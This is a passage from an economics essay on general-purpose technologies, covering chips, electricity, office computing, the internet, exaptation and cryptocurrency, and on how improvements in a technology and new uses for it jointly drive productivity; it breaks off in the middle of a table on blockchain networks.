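A simplified numerical example shows how the shortfall grows. Suppose the two sides together create a value of *zT* + 12*z* + 12*T*, and their research costs *z*² and *T*². The best joint plan is *z* = *T* = 12, which leaves 144 after costs. Now suppose each side receives half of the value but pays for all of its own research. If the car maker started at 12, the chip company would choose a chip quality of 6. The car maker would then cut to 4.5, the chip company would cut to about 4.1, and they would end up at 4 each, with 80 left after costs.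 Halving each side's reward cuts *z* and *T* by two-thirds, because each cut by one side gives the other a reason to cut too.

The users also affect one another. If car makers buy more chips, the company improves its chips, and the makers of hearing aids benefit without paying anything. Firms in each sector would therefore like those in other sectors to go first. Some sectors don't buy the chip at all because it isn't good enough for them, which gives the company less reason to improve it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg sum up the result as "too little, too late". Their proof assumes that the chip company's share of the value doesn't grow as quality rises, which they think is plausible.

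A rich and demanding customer can start this process. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Defense Department wanted components far more advanced than anyone could yet make, and it took on some of the risk by promising to buy them. According to *Computers and Semiconductors*, by the economic historian Langlois, military buyers cared more about reliability than price, and computer makers then replaced them as the main customers. Cheaper chips increased the demand for computers, which in turn lowered the cost of chips. By the mid-1970s, government purchases were less than 10% of the market.

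Sharing the technology cheaply also helps. AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, licensed the transistor to other firms at low prices and taught them how to make it. Langlois attributes this mainly to an antitrust settlement. But AT&T's managers also expected the telephone business to gain more from other firms' improvements to the transistor than it lost in licence fees, so their policy was close to the one the model implies.

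### The cost of poor forecasts

In a second version of the model, the two sides take turns. The chip company brings out a new generation, the users build on it, and the company responds. A car maker with no idea what the next chip will do can only design for the present one. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg find that the worse each side is at foreseeing the other's next move, the smaller each step is and the lower the level at which both technologies settle. They represent this uncertainty by making firms give less weight to the future, which they admit is a shortcut that avoids modeling the uncertainty itself.

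Computer makers knew, for example, that Intel's 586 processor was due in late 1992, with about two million transistors and at least twice the performance of the 486. They could design part of their next machines in advance, but needed the chip itself to test the rest. Intel sold other components for personal computers without making a profit because doing so taught it what its next processors should include.

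This gives a technical trend a role that the five-step argument leaves out. A computer maker could not use Moore's law to predict which product would sell, but could use it to estimate what chips would be available in two or three years and start work before they existed. If the model is right, a trend that people trust makes new uses arrive sooner, even though nobody can predict from the trend what those uses will be. The paper contains no estimate of how large this effect was in computing.

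### Smooth prices and sudden uses

In the same model, more sectors adopt the technology as it gets better and cheaper. Each sector adopts it at its own price, so a smooth trend can lead to sudden changes. Suppose a chip costs $1,000 and its price halves every two years.

| Buyer | Most the buyer would pay | Time until the price is low enough |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | $400 | 2.6 years |
| Car maker | $100 | 6.6 years |
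| Toy maker | $10 | 13.3 years |

The car maker has no reason to buy the chip until the seventh year, when its price has fallen far enough. Someone who saw only the car maker's orders might look for a special event that year, even though the price had been falling at the same rate all along.

A mechanical clock uses gears cut for the purpose to slow its movement down. A digital clock does the same job with a chain of identical circuits, each of which halves the speed. The digital method is very wasteful of parts, so it made sense only once they cost almost nothing. According to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, the price of a kilobit of memory fell from more than four dollars in the early 1970s to less than one cent about twenty years later.

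The table gives only the earliest possible dates, because somebody also has to pay to develop each use, and the more that costs, the later the use arrives. Suppose the car maker must spend $50 million to develop an engine controller and would then put one in each of the million cars it makes a year. After 6.6 years the chip costs as much as it is worth to the company, which leaves nothing to pay for the development. To recover the $50 million within a year of sales, the company needs to gain $50 on each car, and the chip's price doesn't fall far enough for that until 8.6 years have passed.

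A use that nobody has yet thought of may never arrive, and the trend in technical improvement can at most rule out some dates as too early. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg ask, for example, who would have thought of mixing fuel and air in a car engine as "computing". In oil exploration, by contrast, the method already existed and only the price had to fall.

### The electric factory

In *Computer and Dynamo*, David compared the computer with the dynamo, an electric generator, to explain why a major technology can take decades to raise productivity. Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. Yet in 1900 a thoughtful observer would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. Electric motors then supplied less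 than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. By 1930, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg report, they supplied more than 80%.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a steel shaft running the length of the building. Belts carried power from the shaft to the machines, so the owner had to group machines by how much power they needed and keep them close to the engine. The first electric factories often kept this arrangement. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in a survey also called *General Purpose Technologies*, describe textile firms that replaced the steam engine with an electric motor driving the same shafts.

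An owner who treated the electric motor as just a cheaper steam engine would have missed most of its value. The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and could then put machines wherever the work required. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that electricity reduced the energy needed to drive machinery, but that the extra output from the same workers and equipment mattered more.

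This is good evidence that users have to invent something before a technology raises productivity. It is weaker evidence that the technology was already finished when they did, because the price of electric power fell steadily over the first three decades of the twentieth century and motors kept improving. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the recovery in productivity growth to the years after 1915, when central power grids and separate motors for individual machines were spreading. A factory owner who had thought of the new layout in 1890 might not have been able to buy the power for it.

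They also compare electricity with information technology (IT), meaning computers, software and related equipment. The price of IT fell at least a hundred times faster than the price of electricity had, yet IT spread more slowly. This counts against the view that the speed of improvement sets the speed of diffusion, which Sam Altman seems to hold when he compares AI with Moore's law. One possible reason is that rapid improvement makes waiting worthwhile, since a firm that expects next year's machine to cost half as much may put off buying one. The comparison is loose, though, because it sets electricity's share of factory horsepower against IT's share of all business equipment and buildings.

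### What office users had to invent

Economists call this work by users *co-invention*. It covers everything users must invent, in products, working methods and organisation, before they benefit from the technology. The most detailed evidence comes from office computing.

In the 1980s large organisations ran their payrolls, accounts and reservations on mainframes, central computers that staff used through simple terminals. By the end of the decade they could link personal computers to smaller shared machines, an arrangement called client/server. Technologists expected a quick switch because client/server was supposed to combine the power of a mainframe with the convenience of a personal computer. Mainframe makers' sales and market values fell sharply, but most customers were slow to move their important systems.

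Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, tested several explanations by following 12,545 sites, close to 60% of the large computer users in the United States, from 1988 to 1994. If the benefits of switching decided when sites moved, those with the most complex systems should have moved first, because they suffered most from the old arrangement. They should have moved last if the deciding factor was the cost of co-invention. The evidence favoured the co-invention explanation and counted against the popular theories that IBM had locked its customers in or that computer departments were blocking change to protect themselves.

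Some of the delay was technical, because even basic programming tools for the new systems were hard to get at first. The sample also left out organisations that had never owned a mainframe. They had nothing to convert and may have adopted the new systems much faster, so the results apply to established organisations.

Bresnahan (2002), in *Prospects for an Information-Technology-Led Productivity Surge*, estimates that for every dollar IT sellers spend on invention, buyers spend about 3 to 10 dollars on technical work, mostly writing and maintaining software. Inventing the business side costs 3 to 10 times as much as the sellers' and buyers' technical work combined, or about 12 to 110 dollars. This includes deciding what the system is for, redesigning jobs, and working out which improvements customers will value. For example, when airlines put ticketing terminals into travel agencies, both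 had to reorganise. These figures are only orders of magnitude, but even at the low end the sellers' inventions are a small part of the total cost.

By Bresnahan's account, early adopters of such systems typically struggle for about five years, and the rest follow over perhaps another five, copying what worked. Software for a single person requires little co-invention, because a company can give a clerk a spreadsheet without changing the clerk's job. Such a product may still be held back if, like e-mail, it is worth little until many others use it. Once enough people do, it can spread very quickly. The delay between a technology and its effects therefore varies, even within computing. Bresnahan adds that many technologies are "fizzles", which means that their makers announce them as revolutions but users never invent much for them.

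A dominant supplier can also hold users back. Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, argue that IBM's mainframes did much to automate office work at first, but that IBM's hold on the market later slowed progress. Unable to challenge IBM directly, competitors built minicomputers and workstations for customers whom the mainframe did not suit. Sales for these new uses paid for improvements until the machines, linked by networks, could take over the work of large offices.

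### Computers and the productivity statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the productivity paradox. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, documents the slowdown in US total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers, skills and equipment do not explain. It grew by 1.45% a year from 1929 to 1966, but by 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989.

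David reviews three explanations. The statistics may have missed real gains, enthusiasts may have oversold computers, or the gains may have required changes that take decades, as they did with the dynamo. He prefers the third explanation. It can explain why computers did not end the slowdown, but not why the slowdown began, because it began years before Intel sold its first microprocessor.

Computers added little to growth in the 1980s largely because there were not yet enough of them. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) cites an estimate that computers made up less than 1% of the economy's inputs between 1980 and 1992 and contributed about 0.2 percentage points of the 2.3% yearly growth. Even rapid improvement in computers could not raise overall growth much when they were such a small share of inputs.

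Labor productivity, or output per hour, grew by 1.49% a year from 1973 to 1995 and by 2.70% a year from 1995 to 2000. Jorgenson and colleagues used growth accounting to divide this 1.21-point increase among its sources. The method multiplies the growth of each input by that input's share of total costs. If IT makes up 5% of costs and firms give each worker 12% more of it every year, IT contributes 0.6 points to annual productivity growth. The method attributes any growth that the inputs don't explain to greater efficiency.

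| Source of the increase after 1995 | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Greater efficiency in making IT | 0.34 |
| More IT per hour worked | 0.61 |
| Greater efficiency in the rest of the economy | 0.28 |
| Other equipment and workers' skills | about 0 |

The table doesn't list chips separately, but they contribute to the figure in its first line. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) had already traced much of the gain in efficiency to the industries that make computers and semiconductors. Making and using IT together account for almost 80% of the increase.

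The second line measures how much equipment firms had, whatever they did with it, so the first two lines don't separate the contribution of better technology from that of new uses. Firms bought more equipment partly because prices were falling faster, by 7.3% a year instead of 3.3%. Some of the benefit of redesigned work is in the second line, and some may be in the third. Jorgenson and colleagues advise reading the figure for IT use as including the reorganisation that went with it. Growth accounting therefore doesn't settle how much credit belongs to better technology and how much to new uses, for much the same reason that the 81 in the first example can't be assigned to either.

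From 2000 to 2005 productivity grew even faster, by 3.09% a year, although growth in IT investment fell from about 22% a year to less than 2%. IT explained only 24% of the increase in productivity growth relative to 1973–1995. These figures fit Bresnahan's 2002 forecast that the inventions of the late 1990s would bring most of their benefits in the new century, but there are other possible explanations. The business cycle and stronger competition may both have helped, and equipment per hour worked rose partly because people worked fewer hours.

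Forecasters who extended the productivity trend itself did badly. In January 1997 the Congressional Budget Office projected growth of about 1.2% a year for the next decade, just as the surge was starting. The official figure for 1996 was 0.8% at the time, but later revisions raised it to 2.7%. By 2001 the Office had raised its projection to 2.7%. Jorgenson and colleagues expected 2.5% a year for the decade after 2005, but the surge faded after about 2004 and growth stayed well below their forecast.

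### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that hidden investment by users makes productivity statistics misleading. Firms adopting a general-purpose technology spend heavily on new processes and training, which national accounts mostly do not count as investment. Measured productivity first falls below the true figure and later rises above it, forming a J on a graph.

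Suppose a firm produces 100 units a year, and then its staff spend a tenth of their time for one year redesigning how they work. Output falls to 90 units for the same hours, so the firm looks 10% less productive, although it has also produced a better way of working. In later years, the redesign raises annual output to 103 units. The firm then looks 3% more productive than at the start, but the statistics never recorded the redesign as an investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting such investments associated with computer hardware and software would have put the level of US total factor productivity in 2017 about 16% above the official figure.

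The theory is plausible, and Bresnahan's cost figures support it. But it makes disappointing statistics hard to interpret. A firm that spends a tenth of its time on a redesign looks 10% less productive whether or not the redesign will ever work. At the bottom of the J, the figures can therefore be the same for a technology that is about to raise productivity and one that never will. Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred the size of the hidden investment from firms' stock-market values, but this helps only to the extent that investors can tell the two kinds of technology apart.

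### Co-invention and AI

In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (GPT here means general-purpose technology), Bresnahan (2024) applies the idea of co-invention to AI. The early commercial uses of AI were narrow but extremely profitable, and he finds that they arose where firms did not first have to rebuild their business around software and digital data (a "digital transformation"). Comparable uses throughout the economy would cause a boom, but every path he sees to them includes digital transformation as a key step.

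Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, note that AI first affected internet search, digital advertising, customer relationship management and protein structure prediction, all of which were already digital. They expect more trouble in agriculture, construction and financial services, and think the obstacles may lie less in the technology than in incentives and the cost of reorganising. Banks were among the first businesses to computerise, but they have many complex old systems, and Bresnahan and Greenstein found that the sites with the most complex old systems were slow to change.

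Azoulay and colleagues also worry that if a few firms control the leading models, other companies will have less reason to build on them. This is the pricing problem from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, and it resembles Arnold Kling's fear that laboratories will copy any application that succeeds.

Bresnahan's argument applies best to AI that a company builds into its operations. A chatbot that helps one person write a letter is more like a spreadsheet, because nobody else's job has to change. His earlier analysis implies that personal uses of AI should spread fast, while uses that require reorganisation should lag by five to ten years. A forecast that gives a single date for AI's effects would miss that difference.

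### A label for winners?

Economists usually give steam, electricity and computers as examples of general-purpose technologies. A sceptic can object that economists use the label only after a technology has succeeded. If so, it would be true by definition that general-purpose technologies transform economies, and calling AI one of them would assume what the forecaster needs to show.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg wrote that their approach is useful only if it can pick out the important technologies "at the outset". Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies spread, improve and help people invent things to some extent, so the important ones differ from the rest in how much they do so. They date the start of a technology's era to the year when it reaches a 1% share in the median industry, which gives 1894 for electricity and 1971 for IT. But they chose those two technologies knowing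 that both had later spread. In another study, Bresnahan has tried to avoid hindsight by asking what inventors knew when they made things that others later built on.

Economists can also apply the definition before the outcome is known. *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, a Brookings working paper, concludes that generative AI, which produces text and images, has the characteristics of both a general-purpose technology and an invention that improves research itself, as the microscope did. It adds that such technologies have historically entered the economy slowly. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) still call the effect on labour productivity uncertain in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*.

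This answers only part of the objection. We can easily check early on whether a technology is improving, and almost as easily how widely people use it. But the sceptic doubts that it will set off enough invention in the sectors that use it, and early examples don't prove that more will follow. As with Rosenberg's anecdotes, we would also need to count the failures. Bresnahan's fizzles suggest that there were many in business computing alone, and David recalls the unfulfilled promise, at the start of the atomic age, of power too cheap to meter.

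Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory that technology and its uses reinforce each other makes a testable prediction. If they are right, research by the chip maker and research by its users should together raise productivity by more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra effect should be large early in a technology's life and shrink as it matures. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg wrote down the equation that would test this but did not estimate it, because they would have needed to identify all or most of the sectors using the technology and find out what each spent on research.

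## Which uses of the internet were foreseen, and which had to wait for a better network

Step 2 of the argument is that nobody could have predicted new uses from the improvement trend. Moore's list of future devices has already narrowed that claim for chips. We can test it more closely on the internet, because some of the internet's planners published their expectations of how people would use it before they built it.

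People who call a use unanticipated may mean that nobody had imagined it, that nobody expected it to matter so much, or that nobody knew when it would work. Forecasts will omit a use nobody has imagined and underestimate one that people have underrated, but if only the timing is unknown, they may get only the date wrong. AT&T showed a videophone at the 1964 World's Fair in New York and began selling the service in 1970, but hardly anyone wanted it at the price. A visitor to the fair who expected people to be making video calls soon was right about the use but about forty years too early.

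### How email took over the ARPANET

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a network that the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, opened in 1969 with four sites. Robert Taylor, who ran ARPA's computing office from 1966, worried that the agency was paying several times over for the same expensive computing resources, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). A program written for one make of computer would not run on another, so researchers kept rewriting each other's software. Bolt Beranek and Newman's *A History of the ARPANET* (1981) reports ARPA's estimate that this more than doubled national spending on creating and maintaining software. With a network, a researcher in Boston could run a program on the machine in California where it already worked. *The ARPA Network*, an early account of the planning, predicted that sharing hardware would be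 "probably the first activity".

Email existed before the network did. People who shared one large computer could leave messages for each other on it. In 1971 Ray Tomlinson made it possible to send messages between computers by combining one of these mail programs with a program for copying files between machines. He was an engineer at Bolt Beranek and Newman, the firm that built and ran the ARPANET. *Talking Headers* (Hafner and Lyon, 1996) calls his program technically trivial, but describes how quickly people came to depend on it. Stephen Lukasik, ARPA's director, carried a 30-pound terminal on his travels and checked his mail every hour during meetings. His managers started using email too because they found it was the fastest way to get his approval.

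Bolt Beranek and Newman called the success of network mail "the largest single surprise" of the programme. One of the planners' more distant goals was for programs on one computer to use programs on another, and this grew more slowly than other uses.

There is poor evidence for the claim, often made in popular histories, that email made up three-quarters of ARPANET traffic by 1973. Hafner and Lyon attribute the figure to a study Lukasik commissioned. In *Was email really already 75% of ARPANET traffic by 1973?*, the historian Haigh (2020) asked colleagues for the source, and one of them found an article by Lukasik that dates the study to 1974. Haigh warned that writers copy such figures from Wikipedia, which can then cite those writers as its source. In *questions on arpanet*, a message to an internet history mailing list, Crocker (2004) remembered hearing through the 1970s that most traffic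 came from Telnet, the program for working on a distant computer.

Both could be right, depending on what they counted. Braden (2004), replying on the same list, pointed out that Telnet sent every keystroke separately. Somebody typing a 40-character command could send 40 tiny messages and receive 40 more as the distant computer echoed each character, while a long email might need only a few. So Telnet could have accounted for more messages even if email carried more text. A 1976 study quoted by Hardy (1996), in *The Evolution of ARPANET email*, described mail as the most visible kind of traffic, "if not the heaviest". Email was very popular within a few years, but the 75% figure is not reliable.

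### What Licklider and Taylor expected

The *Email Bibliographic Timeline* (2022) records that in October 1967, two years before the network opened, people already gave email as one reason for building it. Hardy therefore goes too far in arguing that the planners never considered email and that its creation was "completely unanticipated". Hafner and Lyon also go too far in saying that the inventors had only resource sharing in mind.

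In 1968 Taylor and J. C. R. Licklider, an earlier head of the same ARPA office, published *The Computer as a Communication Device*. They predicted that within a few years people would communicate better through a machine than face to face. They expected that nobody would send letters or telegrams, that people would rarely travel just for business, and that online communities would form around common interests instead of a common location. Each person would have a program that handled minor matters for them and kept a record of who their friends were. They described ARPA's planned network, then meant to link 14 computers, as a step towards this.

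So people had imagined networked communication, and one of them was in charge of the project. But Licklider and Taylor emphasized people building and changing a shared model of a problem. Their example was a project meeting at which participants sat round a square of tables with six screens in the middle, and any of them could move a pointer that everyone else could see. They wrote that passing messages along, which many engineers wanted computers to do, was important but was not what they had in mind. Email did only this simpler job.

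Hardy suggests why specialists might have underrated email. They were absorbed in harder problems, such as routing data and getting different computers to understand each other. Tomlinson thought email was such a natural use of a network that nobody believed it needed research. If this is right, experts may be especially bad at ranking uses, because they notice the ones that are difficult to build.

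Licklider and Taylor did better on timing by projecting a trend in costs. They estimated that an hour of communication through a computer would cost each user about $16, of which $5 was for processing. Processing costs had been halving every two years or faster, so three halvings in six years would bring the $5 down to less than 65 cents. They concluded that computing would soon be cheap enough. They worried about terminals, which no company would mass-produce until there was a mass market, and about telephone lines, whose price was falling much more slowly. They expected the lines to become the largest cost within six years.

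Licklider and Taylor thought that working networks might reach a critical size in as little as six years. That was about right for researchers, who depended on email by the mid-1970s. Most households had to wait until the 1990s or later, largely because they needed affordable connections and personal computers cheap enough to use as terminals. Licklider and Taylor could not predict from the price trend which use would become most popular, but it helped them see what would delay the others.

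Forecasting also became easier once a few thousand people were using email. In 1981 Bolt Beranek and Newman predicted that network mail would "sweep the country", but not overnight, because more people would first need terminals.

### How often things find a second purpose

Biologists use *exaptation* for a feature that evolved for one purpose, or for none, and then proved useful for another. Researchers who study innovation have borrowed the term for products, and their usual example is the microwave oven. In 1945 an engineer at Raytheon noticed that a magnetron, a part of a radar set, had melted the candy bar in his pocket, and the company was selling microwave ovens two years later.

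Stories like this don't show how common exaptation is. In *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving*, Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio made what they believe is the first measurement for any industry. They chose medicines because regulators record what a drug is for when it goes on sale, and doctors may then prescribe it for other things. They took 83 new drugs that US regulators approved between 1998 and 2000 and listed every effective use that had emerged by 2013. Two people judged whether each use was a different function or an extension of the original use to a similar disease. They did not count a use as an exaptation if anyone had published the idea before the drug went on sale.

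They found 430 later uses, of which 179, or about 42%, were exaptations. If we add the 151 uses the drugs were first sold for, exaptations made up about 31% of the total. About 20 of the later uses were breakthroughs that gave patients a new or radically better treatment, and about 95% of those were exaptations.

The number of exaptations varied enormously from drug to drug. Forty-six of the 83 had none, while thalidomide had 45, a quarter of the total. A German company introduced thalidomide as a sedative in 1956 and withdrew it after it caused severe birth defects. In 1964 a doctor gave it to a patient in agony from a complication of leprosy, hoping only to sedate him, and the complication cleared up. Researchers later found uses for it in cancer and AIDS. Someone who knew in 2000 that new drugs gain two exaptive uses on average would still have had little idea which drugs would gain them.

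This is unusually clean evidence that new uses can appear without technical improvement, because a drug's molecule stays the same after it goes on sale. It is weaker evidence about chips or networks, where the technology is improving while people look for uses. Email on the ARPANET would not count as an exaptation under the study's rule, because people had published the idea before the network opened. The microwave oven is a much better example of a use nobody had imagined.

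### VisiCalc and the computer it sold

VisiCalc, the spreadsheet program that people bought an Apple II to run, was also based on an old idea. Accountants had used paper spreadsheets for generations, and by the end of the 1960s a few large companies had programs that calculated budgets on a grid. Dan Bricklin thought of his version in 1978 at Harvard Business School, where he watched a lecturer correct one number in a table on the blackboard and then have to correct every number that depended on it.

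The Apple II went on sale in 1977, and an advertisement showed a man using it at his kitchen table. Apple had not designed it for financial planning and did not write the program that made businesses want it. This is close to what people have in mind when they stress the role of new uses in technological change, since the machine was on sale before the application existed.

But the original machine was not quite adequate either. In 1977 Apple sold it with as little as 4 kilobytes of memory, and VisiCalc needed 32. VisiCalc also came on a floppy disk, and Apple did not sell a disk drive until 1978. The killer application therefore arrived only about a year after an adequate machine.

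### Ideas that failed around 2000

Investors put billions of dollars into internet companies in the late 1990s, and many of the companies collapsed in 2000 and 2001. Some had ideas that later became huge businesses. This counts against the claim that uses are what is scarce, because if the same idea fails in one decade and succeeds in the next, something other than the idea must have changed.

Video sharing is a good test because early and later sites offered the same basic service. ShareYourWorld.com, founded in 1997, let ordinary people upload clips for others to watch. It closed in 2001, short of money and bandwidth. YouTube opened in 2005, and Google bought it the next year for $1.65 billion.

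A three-minute, modest-quality video clip at 300 kilobits per second contains 54,000 kilobits. A dial-up modem running at its top speed of 56 kilobits per second took about 16 minutes to download it. A broadband line of 1,500 kilobits per second took 36 seconds, so the clip could play as it arrived. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, about 3% of American adults had broadband at home in mid-2000 and about 30% in early 2005. By then many people also owned digital cameras that recorded video, and most web browsers could play video without extra software.

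YouTube, Vimeo, Google Video and Dailymotion all started within a few months of each other, in late 2004 and early 2005. An earlier attempt had failed, so the most likely explanation for several groups starting the same service almost at once is that conditions had become right, though YouTube may simply have been a better company. A forecaster in 2000 who followed the spread of broadband could have made a decent guess at the date. Video now accounts for 80 to 85% of the bits on the internet, according to a rough estimate that Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, gave in an informal message to the same history mailing list (Cerf 2025, *AOL in perspective*).

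YouTube's founders still misjudged how people would use it. They first presented the site as a way for single people to post videos of themselves and find dates. Hardly anyone did, and users uploaded whatever they liked instead. The idea of sharing video was eight years old by then, and the network could now support it, but the founders learned how people wanted to use the site only by watching them.

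The history of online groceries gives less support to the view that steady technical improvement drives change. Webvan, which began delivering in the San Francisco area in 1999, spent roughly $800 million, much of it on automated warehouses, and went bankrupt in 2001. In the same years the British supermarket chain Tesco had staff pick online orders from the shelves of its existing shops, and its service was soon profitable. Tesco's customers had no better internet than Webvan's, and a dial-up modem could already send a grocery order, which is a short list of text, in seconds. Webvan needed far more orders per warehouse than it received, a problem Tesco avoided by using its shops. Smartphones later helped other delivery companies, but the first success did not require better technology.

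### Fibre without traffic

While households waited for broadband, telephone companies laid far more long-distance optical fibre than anyone needed. Many relied on the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The network company WorldCom did much to spread this claim, and the US Commerce Department repeated it in 1998.

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, and Kerry Coffman checked the claim against the available data that year, in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*. They found that traffic had grown about that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but otherwise roughly doubled each year. Over four years, traffic that doubles every year grows 16-fold, while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 25,000-fold. If a company built for the faster rate and traffic grew at the slower one, it would use less than a thousandth of its planned capacity after four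 years.

Engineers made the glut worse by learning to send many colours of light down one fibre, each carrying its own stream of data. This multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground. By 2001, according to a widely quoted estimate, telephone companies were using only about 3% of the fibre they had laid across the United States. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July after an accounting fraud was exposed.

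The lack of uses for this capacity was partly a technical problem. Most homes still had dial-up modems, so households that wanted to watch video could not have filled the long-distance cables. Connections to homes had not kept up with the network between cities. The cheap spare capacity later made it easier for other companies to send video to millions of people, though this did little to help the investors who had paid for the fibre.

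Something similar had happened on the ARPANET. In early 1973 Lawrence Roberts, who led the project, saw that traffic was growing tenfold every ten months and predicted that the network would run out of capacity within nine months. Growth then slowed sharply, to a doubling about every twenty months. Bolt Beranek and Newman suggest that the popular computers on the network had filled up, so new users had no reason to connect. If so, the shortage was in the computers rather than in the network, where Roberts expected it. The scarcest component limits traffic, so a trend in one component stops being a guide to traffic when another runs short.

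### Who gained from being online

Businesses got internet access sooner than most homes did, but they did not all benefit from it in the same way. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein studied 86,879 American business locations in 2000. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reinterpret the results according to how hard each use was to set up and whether it connected a location to the outside world.

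| Type of use | Example | Where businesses were more likely to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, with outsiders | Email and web browsing | Smaller places |
| Basic, within the site | Internal web pages | No consistent difference |
| Advanced, with outsiders | Online sales | No consistent difference |
| Advanced, within the site | Software for planning a firm's operations | Larger cities |

Email needed little expertise and was most valuable to businesses far from their customers and suppliers. Planning software needed a lot of co-invention, which was easier in cities where a firm could hire specialists. Remote firms had a greater need for online sales, but firms in cities had more expertise, and the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out.

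Not everyone who adopts a technology gains from it. In *The Internet and Local Wages* (2012), Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein found that advanced internet use went with noticeably faster wage growth from 1995 to 2000 in only about 6% of US counties, those that already had high incomes, large populations, skilled workers and a lot of IT. Wages in those counties might have grown faster for other reasons, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide. But it fits a study by Dranove and colleagues, described by Agrawal and colleagues, of hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Hospitals in areas with many health IT workers eventually cut their costs, while those without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs six years later.

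A perfect forecast of the spread of internet connections would therefore not have been enough to predict wages correctly in most counties. The businesses had the connection and knew what others were doing with it, but many could not do the same at a worthwhile price.

### Demand-pull and technology-push

Long before the Web, economists were arguing about whether needs or technical opportunities drive innovation. The *demand-pull* view is that inventors respond to what customers want. The *technology-push* view is that advances in science and engineering create possibilities, and inventors then look for customers. The economist Jacob Schmookler provided the best-known support for demand-pull in 1966. He found that patents for railway equipment and other capital goods tended to rise after investment in those industries had risen, as would be expected if inventors were responding to demand.

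Later studies asked companies what had prompted particular innovations. In one of the largest, Sumner Myers and Donald Marquis examined 567 innovations and attributed about three-quarters to some kind of demand and about a fifth to a technical opportunity. Governments could take this as a reason to spend less on basic research and leave innovation to the market.

David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg criticized these studies in *The Influence of Market Demand upon Innovation* (1979). They mainly objected that the researchers had confused demand with need. To an economist, demand is the amount people will buy at each price. If a calculator sells 1,000 units at $100 and 3,000 at $50, the extra sales may come from cheaper production, with no change in what customers want. Myers and Marquis had even counted firms' improvements to their own manufacturing as responses to demand. Needs, by contrast,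 are almost unlimited. People have always wanted cures for diseases, so the wish for a cure cannot explain why one arrives in a particular decade.

The objection works well against easy explanations of email. Bolt Beranek and Newman sensibly attributed its success to the fact that letters took days and busy people were hard to reach by telephone. But both had been true for decades. They help explain why people liked email once they had it, but we need the network to explain why it spread in the 1970s.

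Mowery and Rosenberg thought that an innovation needs both a technical possibility and a market, and that studies looking for a single cause will usually find the one they define most loosely. Schmookler's evidence holds up better than the surveys because he measured spending instead of asking firms about their motives. But it concerns improvements to products that already had buyers, and customers can't ask for a use that nobody has thought of.

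In his later work on uncertainty, Rosenberg explained why even inventors often miss such uses. New technologies tend to be primitive at first, and many are built to solve one narrow problem. The steam engine began as a pump for flooded mines. Its wider uses came only after a long series of improvements, which engineers made partly because the pump was already worth paying for.

Exaptation, in which an innovation starts from what an existing thing turns out to be able to do, fits neither of the two views well. In *Exploring the dynamics of novelty production through exaptation*, a history of products made from coal tar, Andriani and Kaminska (2020) argue that theories of technological change overlook it. Starting with a problem may still help. *The Emergence of Novel Product Uses*, a study of how people repurpose IKEA furniture, argues that people who start with a problem are freer to try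 anything that might solve it than people who start with a product, who find it hard to see past its intended function.

Email itself developed partly this way. When Lukasik complained to Roberts that his messages were piling up in a mess, Roberts came back the next day with a program that could list, file and delete them. Other ARPANET users then wrote their own versions, which within a few years could also forward messages and address replies automatically.

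## Cryptocurrency and the hype cycle

Chips, electric motors and the internet all came to have important uses, though sometimes only after a long wait. The argument includes cryptocurrency because it supposedly never did, even though engineers kept improving it and investors kept funding it. Venture capital firms invested more than $30 billion in the sector in 2021, according to Galaxy Digital, a crypto investment firm.

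### How blockchains improved

Each computer that maintains a blockchain holds a copy of it. One of them gathers new transactions into a block, and the others check the block and add it to their copies. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who altered an old payment would have to redo every later block. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto launched Bitcoin in January 2009. Its computers compete to add the next block by doing huge numbers of otherwise useless calculations, and the winner collects new bitcoins and fees. For a blockchain, improvement usually means more transactions per second, lower fees, and a shorter wait until a payment is safe from reversal.

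Bitcoin is slow by design. A one-megabyte block holds about 4,000 transactions of 250 bytes each, and the network adds a block about every 600 seconds, so it can handle roughly seven transactions a second. A careful seller waits for six blocks, or about an hour, before treating a payment as final. An upgrade in 2017 let blocks hold slightly more transactions, but users still have to outbid one another on fees when the network is busy. The average fee passed $50 in December 2017 and $120 on one day in April 2024.

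Most of the improvement came from newer networks. Ethereum, which launched in 2015, also stores programs that move money automatically when certain conditions are met. Solana, which launched in 2020, was designed mainly for speed. The figures below are rough. The first row gives Bitcoin's capacity, which hardly anyone used in 2009, and the other rows give actual traffic.

| Network | Transactions a second | Typical fee | Wait until a payment is hard to reverse |
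|---|---|---|---|
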